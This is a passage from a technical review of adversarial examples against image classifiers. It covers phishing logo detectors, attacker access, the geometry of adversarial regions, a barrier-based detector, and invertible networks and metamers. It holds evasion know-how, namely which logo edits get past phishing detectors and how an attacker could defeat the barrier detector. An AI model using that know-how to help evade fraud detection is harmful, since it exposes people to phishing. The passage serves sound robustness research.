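The comparison has limits. The researchers perturbed only the logo, and an attacker who optimised the whole page against the whole system might do better. Removing a logo also has a drawback that the low detection rate doesn't reflect, because visitors use logos to recognise the brand. The test used research models, so the same edits could have very different effects on a commercial product that also checks other signs of fraud.

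These figures also give a rough ceiling on what a defence against standard attacks could achieve here. If Phishpedia were completely immune to projected gradient descent but otherwise unchanged, its detection rate under that attack would return to 67.7%, a gain of 9.4 points. The rate for recoloured logos would stay at 17.9% unless the immunity carried over to changes of colour.

A much simpler measure, adding newer versions of the brands' logos to the reference images, had a larger effect on real phishing pages. When Ji and colleagues did this, Phishpedia's detection rate for familiar brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. Reading the text in a logo can also help. PhishIntention does this, and it recognised a Facebook logo that Phishpedia missed. Ji and colleagues recommend combining text recognition with visual comparison, and suggest rescaling images and removing noise to weaken small perturbations.

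Adding images makes the reference list slower to search. PhishIntention raised no false alarms on 2,500 legitimate pages, compared with 406 for Phishpedia, but its additional checks also made it miss more phishing. On the full collection, which included brands that were new to the models, PhishIntention caught 52.7% of the pages and Phishpedia caught 70.5%.

### How much access attackers have

Phishers may also avoid standard attacks because they can't get the access these attacks require. Even a black-box attack can take hundreds of queries. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% reported that an outsider had the access needed for a white-box attack at the time of use, compared with 34.6% for a black-box attack.

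The survey also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries an outsider can submit | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | n/a |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | n/a |

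The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Most of the published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few systems set a limit in that range. These attacks can still run on systems that allow more than 1,000 queries, which 24% of respondents had. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes too much access, but that all six kinds of attack they examined, including evasion, are possible against some real systems.

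These percentages measure access, not successful attacks. Being able to query a model doesn't guarantee that an attack will work, and attackers may still fool a model they can't query by using an adversarial example made on a different one. The respondents worked on many kinds of AI, not only vision, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities. The results are a useful first estimate, but we can't infer from them what share of deployed image classifiers is at risk.

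Systems can also restrict access indirectly. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning models at the bottom. The system's response is delayed and reflects several layers, so an attacker can't easily tell which layer stopped a message or use the response to guide the next small change.

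Deployed vision systems face a different problem from the one researchers usually study. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences held between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, just three gave a cost in money, and none took human effort into account.

A 2021 contest shows why human effort matters when comparing attacks. Participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners' attack was better by the usual measure, the number of queries, but a criminal who wants a page online quickly might prefer the third-place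 team's.

An attacker also doesn't need gradients to exploit the weaknesses that gradients reveal. In response to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. The paper is about malware, and it assumes such an attacker rather than reporting a real one, but the point applies to images as well. If an image model misclassifies many slightly altered versions of an image, trial and error may find some of them, so researchers who use gradients could still be testing for a weakness that matters in practice.

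### When a robust model is worth its cost

Even if standard attacks do occur, a defence can cost more than the attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, advise most companies against building robust models. They cite computing costs that can easily be 100 to more than 1,000 times those of ordinary training, and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. They argue that changes to the rest of the system can often reduce the risk more cheaply.

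They support this with a calculation similar to Goodfellow's. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that no attack on the robust model does, although the robust model still makes its usual errors. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models break even when

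z = A × p.

If ordinary accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs come from attackers, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. Including the cost of training raises this threshold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudulent loan, for example, can cost far more than an honest mistake, because the lender may never recover the money. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, then by the same calculation the robust model could lose about 48 percentage points of accuracy before the ordinary model became the better choice.

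But the calculation also assumes that the robust model stops every attack, and the phishing results make this doubtful. If it stops only one attack in ten because the others use visible changes, the acceptable loss of accuracy in the example with expensive attacks falls from 48 points to about 9. With equal costs, it falls to about a tenth of a point. A company therefore needs to know how often attackers use the changes that a defence covers, as well as how often they attack, and hardly anyone has this information for vision systems.

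### Why the missing incidents prove little

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no attacks that used adversarial examples or gradients. Raff and colleagues also describe the evidence of real attacks as limited. Their introductory examples involve ordinary people, such as the Twitter users who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages.

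A public database can contain only incidents that somebody noticed, understood and reported. A successful standard attack may go unnoticed, since the altered image looks normal and the model gives no warning. Companies also have little reason to publicise a weakness that others could exploit. Few of the 28 companies in a sample cited by Raff and colleagues were prepared to look for such weaknesses, since only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of evasion attacks in practice, so the lack of database entries doesn't mean that nobody has attacked a deployed model.

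The phishing studies are better evidence because the researchers examined the attackers' pages directly. They found that visible changes are common and that many of them work. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' view that a realistic threat model can't exclude large changes. The studies don't establish how often attackers use small changes, and their results may not carry over to face recognition or road signs, where attackers have different aims and less control over the image.

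Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, ending their slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Security companies could help settle the question by reviewing pages that their detectors confidently passed and that victims later reported as phishing. If attackers are using standard attacks, those pages are a more promising place to look than pages on which the detector was uncertain.

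## Are adversarial examples cut off from the images of the class they imitate?

We can test the geometric claim that standard attacks are "disconnected" using a photograph of a revolver, altered so that a model confidently labels it "golf ball". We average it with a real photograph of a golf ball in varying proportions and record the model's confidence in "golf ball" for each mixture. If the claim is right, that confidence will drop sharply somewhere between the two photographs.

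### The straight path

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 pairs of images with a normally trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network. In each pair, they altered one image with a norm-limited targeted attack so that the model gave it the other image's class. Confidence in that class was high for both the altered image and the real one, but the median confidence fell to near zero along the straight path between them. Individual paths often had sharp, erratic drops and a sizeable stretch with almost no confidence.

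Some arithmetic suggests why this happens. Let a be the original revolver, δ the change that the attack adds, and b the real golf ball. A mixture with weight λ on the altered revolver is

λ(a + δ) + (1 − λ)b = [λa + (1 − λ)b] + λδ.

The part in square brackets is an ordinary double exposure of the two photographs. The attack contributes λδ, which shrinks as the golf ball fades in. If the attack changed pixel values by up to 8/255, the change is at most 4/255 halfway along. The attacker also chose δ to work on the revolver alone, so there is no reason to expect a weakened copy to work on a double exposure. Balasubramanian and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

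Balasubramanian and colleagues also consider feature-level targeted attacks, which imitate a particular image instead of a class. The attacker picks a layer of the network and searches for a small δ that brings the layer's output for the altered image as close as possible to its output for the image being imitated. The layer is usually at the very end of the network, so a close match often also gives the altered image a wrong label. This imitates the image more thoroughly, but it still constrains only the two ends of the path. They describe the collapse without giving separate figures for the two kinds of attack.

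Confidence can stay high along a straight path between two pictures of different things. Balasubramanian and colleagues also constructed blind spots, which look like one class but are joined to a real image of another by such a path, with confidence of almost 1.0 throughout.

Their test did not include pairs of unaltered images of the same class for comparison. Confidence might also collapse between two real golf balls, and then the result would not be specific to adversarial examples. Older work suggests that real pairs usually fare better. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) found that a random mixture of two ImageNet photographs with the same predicted label keeps that label about 80% of the time. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight paths between all correctly classified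 test images of ships and found that 89% stayed within the "ship" class. But both studies recorded only the predicted label, and with 1,000 classes, the top prediction can have quite low confidence.

### How high the barriers are

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), using GoogLeNet, a 2014 network trained on ImageNet. They measured loss instead of confidence, so a collapse in confidence appears as a barrier of high loss.

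They took seven pairs of same-class photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and dropped the two pairs in each class whose photographs differed most in loss, leaving 5,000 pairs. To make adversarial pairs, they paired photographs from each class with photographs from a randomly chosen different class, and altered the second photograph in each pair until the network gave it the first one's class. Their attack penalised large changes instead of capping them at a fixed ε. The same filtering left 5,000 adversarial pairs. They computed the loss at 250 steps along the straight path between the two images in each pair.

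The barrier height is the highest loss on the path. The gap is the barrier height minus the higher of the losses at the two ends, so it measures only the rise caused by mixing the pictures.

| | Real–real pairs | Real–adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean barrier height | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Median barrier height | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Mean gap | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Median gap | 0.47 | 5.30 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of confidence, so the median losses at the worst point on the path correspond to a confidence of about 17% for real pairs and 0.25% for adversarial pairs. Mixing only partly explains the surprisingly low figure for real pairs, because the network was already unsure about many of the real photographs before they were mixed. Subtracting the mean gap from the mean barrier height gives the average loss at the less confident end, which is 1.27 for real pairs and 0.63 for adversarial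 ones.

This makes the gap the fairer measure. With a median gap of 0.47, confidence at the worst point is about 63% of confidence at the less confident endpoint, and with a median gap of 5.30 it is only about 0.5%. Adversarial pairs had much larger barriers even though their endpoints were more confident on average.

This is good evidence that the collapse doesn't happen with every pair of images that share a label. But it doesn't isolate the cause, because adversarial pairs differ from ordinary ones in two ways. One image has been altered, and the two images show different things. A useful control would be to alter misclassified photographs of golf balls until the network labels them "golf ball". If the barriers between these and other golf balls stayed low, the difference in subject would be the more likely cause of the collapse, but if they were as high as for the revolver, the attack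 would be the more likely cause.

### Bending the path

There may be a way around a barrier on the straight path. To find one, Vrabel and colleagues take the mixture with the highest loss and alter it to lower the loss. They allow only changes at right angles to the straight path, so that the mixture can't move back towards either image, and they penalise large or grainy changes. The new path runs straight from one image to the altered mixture, then straight to the other image.

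A path with one such bend between two jackfruit photographs kept the loss below 0.001, which means confidence stayed above 99.9%. The altered mixture looked nearly identical to the original mixture, and the largest change was 1–5% of the highest pixel value. Results were similar with real photographs on several other networks, including a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. For transformers trained with more elaborate methods, the loss was at least about 0.05 even on the original photographs, and paths typically needed three or more segments.

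Adversarial examples are harder to connect to real images. When Vrabel and colleagues connected a real golf ball to an image of a revolver altered to be classified as a golf ball, the first bend avoided the main barrier but left smaller ones on both halves of the path, where the loss was still well above 0.001. They had to repeat the procedure on each half. They suggest that an adversarial example lies closer to the edge of the low-loss region because it began as a picture of something else. They show the repeated bending for only this pair. They measured the barriers on straight paths for 5,000 adversarial pairs, but those measurements don't show how many bends are usually needed to avoid them.

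Fawzi and colleagues had already looked for bent paths on a larger scale, using CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. If the straight path between two images left the class, they made the smallest change to its midpoint that restored the label, then repeated the process on each half. They tried this on 1,000 pairs of real photographs, 1,000 pairs of a real photograph and an adversarial example, and 1,000 pairs of a real photograph and random noise altered to receive the photograph's label. They found a path within the class for every pair.

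Adversarial examples are cut off from real images of the class only along the straight path. The evidence indicates that they are connected in the topological sense, which allows any continuous path. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) also gives examples in which a straight path crosses misclassified images while a curved one stays in the class. It leaves open whether such a path exists for every pair of points in a class.

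The paths that Fawzi and colleagues describe as approximately straight can exist even when a barrier on the straight line reduces confidence to near zero. The main reason is that a very small change to an image can have a large effect on the output, so a path can pass within a few grey levels of the straight line and avoid the barrier completely. They also required only that the label stay the same, which is easier than keeping confidence high.

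This also makes the bent paths less meaningful than they sound. The images along them are double exposures of a revolver and a golf ball with a faint corrective pattern, rather than a gradual change through plausible golf balls. Vrabel and colleagues note that their search for this pattern resembles the way attackers make adversarial examples. Because the network is over-sensitive, a tiny change can make it classify a revolver as a golf ball, and another can repair the path between the revolver and the golf ball. Repeating the search on robust models, where small changes have less effect, would be informative.

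### Why a bent path may nearly always exist

Vrabel and colleagues also found a bent path in a small, untrained network with random weights. They searched for two synthetic images that the network assigned to the same class with very low loss, and connected them with a path of four straight segments. Such a path therefore doesn't have to reflect anything a network has learned about golf balls.

They propose an explanation from percolation theory, which studies when scattered open sites join into a route, such as pores that let water through a rock. Suppose the space of possible images is divided into tiny cubes, and a cube is open if the network's output there is close to the required value. On a flat square grid, about 59% of the cells must be open before long routes appear. In higher dimensions the required share falls, because each cube has more neighbours. A common ImageNet input has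 150,528 dimensions, so each cube shares a face with 301,056 others. Even if only one cube in 1,000 were open, each would have about 300 open neighbours on average, and a route could almost always go around a closed cube.

The calculation treats cubes as independent, but a network's outputs for neighbouring images are strongly correlated. Vrabel and colleagues expect this correlation to make connections more likely. They present their result, which covers only untrained networks, as a conjecture with a proof sketch. More speculatively, they suggest that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs, which would explain why the paths between real photographs are so nearly straight.

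*Topological properties of basins of attraction and expressiveness of width bounded* (2020) restates a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues that, in some networks, every class occupies a single connected region. The theorem applies when no layer is wider than the one before, the weight matrices have full rank, and the function applied at each unit is continuous, increasing and able to produce every real number. The proof starts from the set of last-layer responses that favour a given class, which is convex and therefore connected, and works backwards to show that each earlier layer preserves connectedness. Many image classifiers use rectified linear units, which never produce negative numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

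### Pockets or regions

Researchers have argued about the shape of these sets since the first papers on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) studied how well adversarial images withstand added noise and concluded that many lie in relatively dense regions, not at isolated points. This would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If a whole neighbourhood of images fools one network, much of it will probably also fool a second network with slightly different boundaries.

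The two descriptions are compatible, because a region in thousands of dimensions can be wide in most directions and narrow in a few. Tabacof and Valle found that, on ImageNet, Gaussian noise affected images less than noise modelled on the changes that attacks make.

Fawzi and colleagues made a similar measurement on two small networks for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. They identified the 200 directions in which the boundary between classes curves most sharply, and found that noise along these directions caused far more errors than noise at right angles to them. They then calculated what fraction of the ℓ2 norm of various image changes lies in those 200 directions.

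| Change to the image | First network (LeNet) | Second network (NiN) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

An adversarial perturbation is therefore concentrated in the few directions to which the network is most sensitive, while the difference between two ordinary images has only a small component in those directions. This fits the arithmetic for the straight path from an altered revolver to a golf ball, which mostly follows directions to which the network is fairly insensitive but also removes δ, the one component to which it is very sensitive. Narrowness in this sense depends on direction. Random noise seldom flips a label because it is spread over thousands of directions instead of being concentrated in a few, as an attack is.

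An estimate in *Multi-attacks* (2023) seems to support the view that adversarial examples lie in pockets cut off from the images of the class they imitate. The paper describes a single perturbation that, when added to more than 100 photographs, makes an ImageNet network assign each one a class chosen in advance. It explains this with a simple model in which many high-confidence regions, each belonging to some class, surround every photograph. If there are C classes and their arrangement around each photograph is random, a given perturbation has a one in Cⁿ chance of producing the chosen classes for all n photographs, so there must be roughly Cⁿ regions for such a perturbation to exist. With 1,000 classes and 100 photographs, that is 10³⁰⁰ regions.

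This estimate is compatible with the bent paths, because it doesn't measure whether regions of the same class join up elsewhere. Regions that look separate near one photograph may be parts of the same large region, just as a horizontal slice through the crown of a tree contains hundreds of separate discs of wood that all belong to one tree. The estimate is also only as good as the simple model behind it. But it indicates how many different labels an attacker can reach from any starting point, and the paper argues that every defence has to deal with this.

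The newest evidence favours large connected regions. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested six ImageNet networks, including two transformers. They used Fawzi's method to join four photographs with the same predicted label into a loop, then tried to fill the loop with a continuous surface of images that all kept the label. A loop around a hole in the region would be impossible to fill. They filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each network.

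Their procedure checks a finite set of points on each surface, so it could miss very thin gaps. It also allows images with pixel values outside the normal range, which no camera could produce. As a control, they ran it on an artificial region with a known hole, and it correctly failed to fill loops around the hole when the hole was large enough to detect at the test's resolution. It also failed to fill 643 of 1,520 loops in untrained networks, but filled every loop in trained networks of the same design. Bent paths may exist without training, but training seems to make these regions simpler.

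All the photographs in these loops were natural. The evidence that adversarial examples belong to the same connected regions still comes from tests on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, which nobody seems to have repeated on newer networks.

### Can a defender use the barrier?

If adversarial examples have higher barriers than real images, a defender could use this difference to detect them. Vrabel and colleagues built such a detector. For each class, they chose a reference image on which the network had a very low loss. The detector measures the loss along the straight path between a new image and the reference image for its predicted class. It combines this curve with the network's raw class scores and compares the result with those of known examples to decide whether the new image is adversarial.

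They tested it on an existing benchmark with five attacks, two sets of tiny photographs and the VGG-16 network. DeepFool repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest class boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign method in smaller steps. The table gives the detector's accuracy and that of the best of five other detectors, which varies by row.

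| Attack | CIFAR-10: barrier detector | CIFAR-10: best other | CIFAR-100: barrier detector | CIFAR-100: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 95.2% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

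Vrabel and colleagues report that their method beats the others on the two more advanced attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. This is true except for DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where an older detector did better. The comparison somewhat disadvantages their method, because they used one version for all attacks while the benchmark tuned its detectors to each attack separately.

They attribute the weak results on the other attacks to how those attacks work. The fast gradient sign method only pushes an image away from its correct class, whereas DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner steer it towards a particular wrong class, which produces a more distinct barrier. That could explain the 69.8%, but not why the detector's best result on CIFAR-10 was against the basic iterative method, which also only pushes the image away from its correct class.

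A more serious problem is that they didn't test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. They acknowledge that it could fail against one, as most current defences do, but say they skipped this test because attackers can't compute gradients through the detector. That reason is weak because the loss along the path does have a gradient. An attacker who knows or guesses the reference image could therefore try to lower the barrier directly while altering the picture. This seems feasible, because the blind spots found by Balasubramanian and colleagues show a different object and still have almost no barrier. Until someone tries this attack, the detector's accuracy applies only to attackers who don't know how it works.

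Without such a detector, the barrier makes no difference to an attacker, who submits only the altered image and none of the mixtures.

Nobody in these studies measured paths from images that real attackers submit, such as the phishers' recoloured or blurred logos, so the experiments don't show whether those images have high barriers. Barrier detection would also be awkward to apply to phishing, because harmless pages look so different from one another that no single page would make a good reference image.

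## How can images with the same internal response reveal under-sensitivity?

A standard attack limits the change to an image and looks for the largest effect on the network. To find under-sensitivity, researchers can instead hold the network's response fixed and see how different the image can become.

An ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 class scores, which it converts into confidences in its last step. A photograph with 150,528 values can change slightly in at least 149,528 independent directions while all of these scores stay practically the same. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for networks that process graphs. The ImageNet classifier is under-sensitive if its scores also stay practically the same when changes to the photograph turn a dog into something else.

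### Exchanging what the classifier ignores

Most networks discard information at many points. For example, rectified linear units turn every negative number into zero. If two images produce the same response at one layer, every later layer also responds to them identically. Finding such images usually requires a slow, approximate search.

Jacobsen and colleagues avoided the search by building an invertible network, which can run backwards from its output to the image. Each block of the network splits its input into two halves, a and b. In the simplest version, it outputs

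(a, b + g(a)),

where g can be a complicated function with trained weights. Because a is still available, one can compute g(a) again and subtract it, which recovers b exactly. The next block changes the other half. After many blocks, the output has as many values as the image. One value per class serves as that class's score, and these scores alone determine the prediction. Jacobsen and colleagues call the remaining values nuisance variables.

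Suppose we have a photograph of a dog and another of a teapot. We run both through the network, keep the dog's class scores z_s and the teapot's nuisance variables z_n, and run the combination backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s(dog), z_n(teapot)).

The network gives x* exactly the same confidence as the dog image for every class. When Jacobsen and colleagues made such exchanges on MNIST and ImageNet, the new image looked like the one that supplied the nuisance variables. If the class scores captured what makes the picture a dog, x* would show a dog, perhaps in the teapot's lighting. They report that they could pair almost any picture with any set of class scores, though some of the ImageNet results had coloured artefacts. They offer the images themselves as evidence and don't report how many people would accept each one as, say, a teapot.

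The network wasn't an unusually poor classifier. It misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, two common networks of the time.

With 1,000 classes, nuisance variables make up more than 99% of the output, so we would expect them to determine the background and the lighting. Surprisingly, they also determine the object. To measure how much they reveal about the label, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the nuisance variables, which the network ignores when it classifies an image. On MNIST, this classifier had a test error of 0.34%, slightly below the 0.39% error from the network's own class scores.

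### Perfect accuracy with a blind coordinate

An artificial task shows how a classifier can be this under-sensitive and still pass every ordinary test. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 10, and the classifier must decide which sphere the point is on.

A classifier could ignore the last coordinate, compute the length of the other 99 and compare it with 5.5. On average, the last coordinate contributes only 1% of the squared length, so this classifier would almost never err on randomly drawn points. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier of this kind can reach perfect accuracy on random points. But if we increase only the last coordinate of a point on the inner sphere until the point reaches the outer sphere, the true label changes and the prediction doesn't.

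Trained networks can have the same fault. The invertible network classified every test point correctly, but swapping nuisance variables moved points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. Jacobsen and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that networks trained on this task can ignore up to 60% of the relevant dimensions and lose almost no accuracy.

### The same test on an ordinary network

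To check that invertibility wasn't the cause, Jacobsen and colleagues tried an approximate version on ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet network. They started from one image and adjusted its pixels over 3,000 steps until its 1,000 class scores nearly matched those of another image. The result again looked like the starting image. Level Set Traversal, the method used to find the blind spots described earlier, doesn't need an invertible network either.

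This version is a targeted attack that aims at every class score and has no norm bound. Without a bound, a teapot image with a dog's scores counts as under-sensitivity when compared with the dog image and as over-sensitivity when compared with the original teapot image. The same is true of the images made by exchange, so the images alone can't distinguish the two faults. The classifier trained on nuisance variables gives independent evidence of under-sensitivity, because its error rate doesn't depend on which starting image is chosen.

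### Why training leaves class information unused

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which is known as cross-entropy. Their explanation uses mutual information, written I(y; x), which measures how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about the label y. An invertible network loses nothing, so all the information in the image about its label must be somewhere in the output:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

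The last term is what the nuisance variables add once the class scores are known. Training raises the first term. Once the class scores are enough to identify every training image, the last term is close to zero and further training can barely reduce the loss. But the nuisance variables may still duplicate information in the class scores. If dogs in the training images always have both a certain fur texture and a certain shape, the class scores can rely on texture alone and leave the shape among the nuisance variables. This causes no errors until the network meets an image in which texture and shape disagree.

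To discourage such unused copies, Jacobsen and colleagues turned training into a contest. The second classifier tries to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and the network trains to make it fail. If p_s is the confidence in the correct class based on the class scores and p_n is the second classifier's confidence in that class, the changed loss is

−log p_s + log p_n.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this sum, which requires a high p_s and a low p_n. It adjusts the second classifier's weights to raise the sum, which requires a high p_n. Another term stabilises training and encourages the nuisance variables to be independent of the class scores.

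They also prove a guarantee for when a cue disappears after training. If the nuisance variables hold no information about the label, the class scores keep all the information about the label still in the image. The proof assumes that losing the cue doesn't make the nuisance variables more informative about the label, and that knowing the nuisance variables doesn't make the class scores more informative about it.

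On MNIST, the changed loss left the ordinary test error almost the same, at 0.38%. Exchanging nuisance variables now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The second classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.70%. Random guessing among ten digits would give an error of about 90%, so the nuisance variables still contained a lot of information about the label, and the condition for the guarantee didn't hold. Jacobsen and colleagues' conclusion that they have fixed the problem is therefore too strong.

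In a harder test, the training images contained an extra cue. In one version, the position of a single pixel on the left border indicated the digit, and the test images had no such pixel. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture during training, and the test images paired textures and digits at random. All the networks made almost no errors on the training images but had high error rates on the test images.

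| Network and loss | Error when the pixel is missing | Error when textures are random |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, changed loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 38 percentage points compares the last row with the ResNet, which has a different design. For the invertible network, the changed loss lowered the error by 22 points in the first version and 14 in the second. This is a substantial gain, although the network still got more than half the digits wrong when the textures were random. These experiments date from 2018 and used only small images of digits.

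### Metamers

Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they have different physical spectra but look the same colour. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to neural networks. Its model metamers are synthetic images that produce nearly the same response as a real photograph in a chosen layer of the network.

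The search starts from grey noise. If A is the layer's response to the photograph and A′ is its response to the current image, gradient descent changes the pixels to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

while the network's weights stay fixed. Each search ran for 24,000 steps, with smaller and smaller steps towards the end. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the two responses matched far better than those of randomly paired images and if the network put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. A match at one layer carries over to every later layer, including the prediction, because each layer works from the output of the one before.

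If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise the objects in its metamers. Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object rather than judge whether the metamer looked identical to the photograph. People can notice many differences that don't affect what an object is, and it would be unfair to penalise a classifier for ignoring them.

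The experiment used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, bicycles and knives. Online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people recognised about 89% of the unaltered photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

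Feather and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger collections, with about 20 participants for each group of networks. Metamers from the early layers looked much like the photographs. For all ten networks, people recognized fewer metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern, so people weren't consistently seeing some other object. The networks still classified the metamers as well as the photographs.

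These networks are under-sensitive in a different way from the invertible one. An exchanged image shows another object, while a late metamer usually shows nothing recognisable. Under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, an oracle would label such a metamer "garbage", so it wouldn't count as an invariance-based adversarial example. It still shows that the network's response can stay the same when everything that lets a person identify the object is gone.

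### What makes metamers recognisable

Feather and colleagues tried several explanations for the mismatch by changing how the networks learned or how the search worked.

| Change | Effect on human recognition of late metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without category labels | Still close to guessing at the last layers |
| Training on images with altered textures, so that the network relies more on shape | No improvement |
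| Training on images with random perturbations | No benefit comparable to adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but still worse than for photographs |
| Ordinary training, with a search that favours smooth images | Some improvement, but less than adversarial training |

All the adversarially trained models had more recognisable metamers than their ordinary counterparts. This wasn't guaranteed, because adversarial training teaches models to ignore small changes that people also ignore, which needn't make them more sensitive to the large changes that people notice.

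The degree of robustness doesn't explain this improvement. Across 26 vision models, more robust ones tended to have more recognisable metamers, with a correlation of 0.73, but most of this correlation came from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. People recognised metamers much more often from the version that smooths its internal signals before reducing their resolution than from the one that begins with filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex, so a robustness score is a poor substitute for testing metamers directly.

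Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Much of what this network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to it, since networks that ignored the same things would have recognised the metamers easily. Other networks recognised more of the robust models' metamers. Across 219 layers from many vision models, the metamers that people recognised were largely those that other networks recognised. Researchers could therefore screen a new model by showing its metamers to other networks before recruiting people.

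A good result on this test means little by itself, because a network that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers but couldn't classify anything. We also can't rule out that each person ignores some things that others notice, because nobody can compute metamers for a human brain. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since changes to training and design removed some of the peculiarities. Adversarial training also helped their networks for recognising speech.

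### Stretch-and-Squeeze

The search for a metamer optimizes only for a matching response. Any difference in appearance is left over from the starting noise, so the metamer may be far from the most extreme image that produces the same response. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) search for extreme images directly.

Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, has two objectives. It starts from a reference image and the network's output for one class, such as "cup". It then looks for an image x that

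- maximises the distance between the responses to x and to the reference in an earlier layer, or between their pixels (stretch), and
- minimises the change in the output for "cup" (squeeze).

Tausani and colleagues compare candidates on the two conflicting objectives separately rather than combining them into one score. One candidate ranks above another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. When neither ranks above the other, they prefer the candidate whose "cup" output is closer to the reference.

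The search uses no gradients. A separate network, the image generator, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. In each round, the method creates 50 codes, measures the tested network's responses to the resulting images, and uses the best 30% to guide the next round. It runs for up to 500 rounds, or 25,000 images, which took about two minutes on the researchers' computer. Because it only needs to measure responses, it could also work on systems whose internals are mostly hidden, including animal brains.

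In a test on 77 class outputs of a robust ResNet-50, images stretched in pixel space ended up an average ℓ2 distance of 271 from their references. This is more than the median distance between two ImageNet photographs, and the maximum possible for images of this size is 388. The class output fell by 34% on average, so it was only approximately fixed. The method also controls only one class's output. Another class's output could rise, so the predicted class isn't guaranteed to stay the same, as it is with an exchange in an invertible network.

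The choice of layer affected how the images changed. Stretching the pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, while stretching a middle layer altered texture and colour. Stretching a deep layer produced different viewpoints or several copies of the object.

### Where the robust network's advantage shrinks

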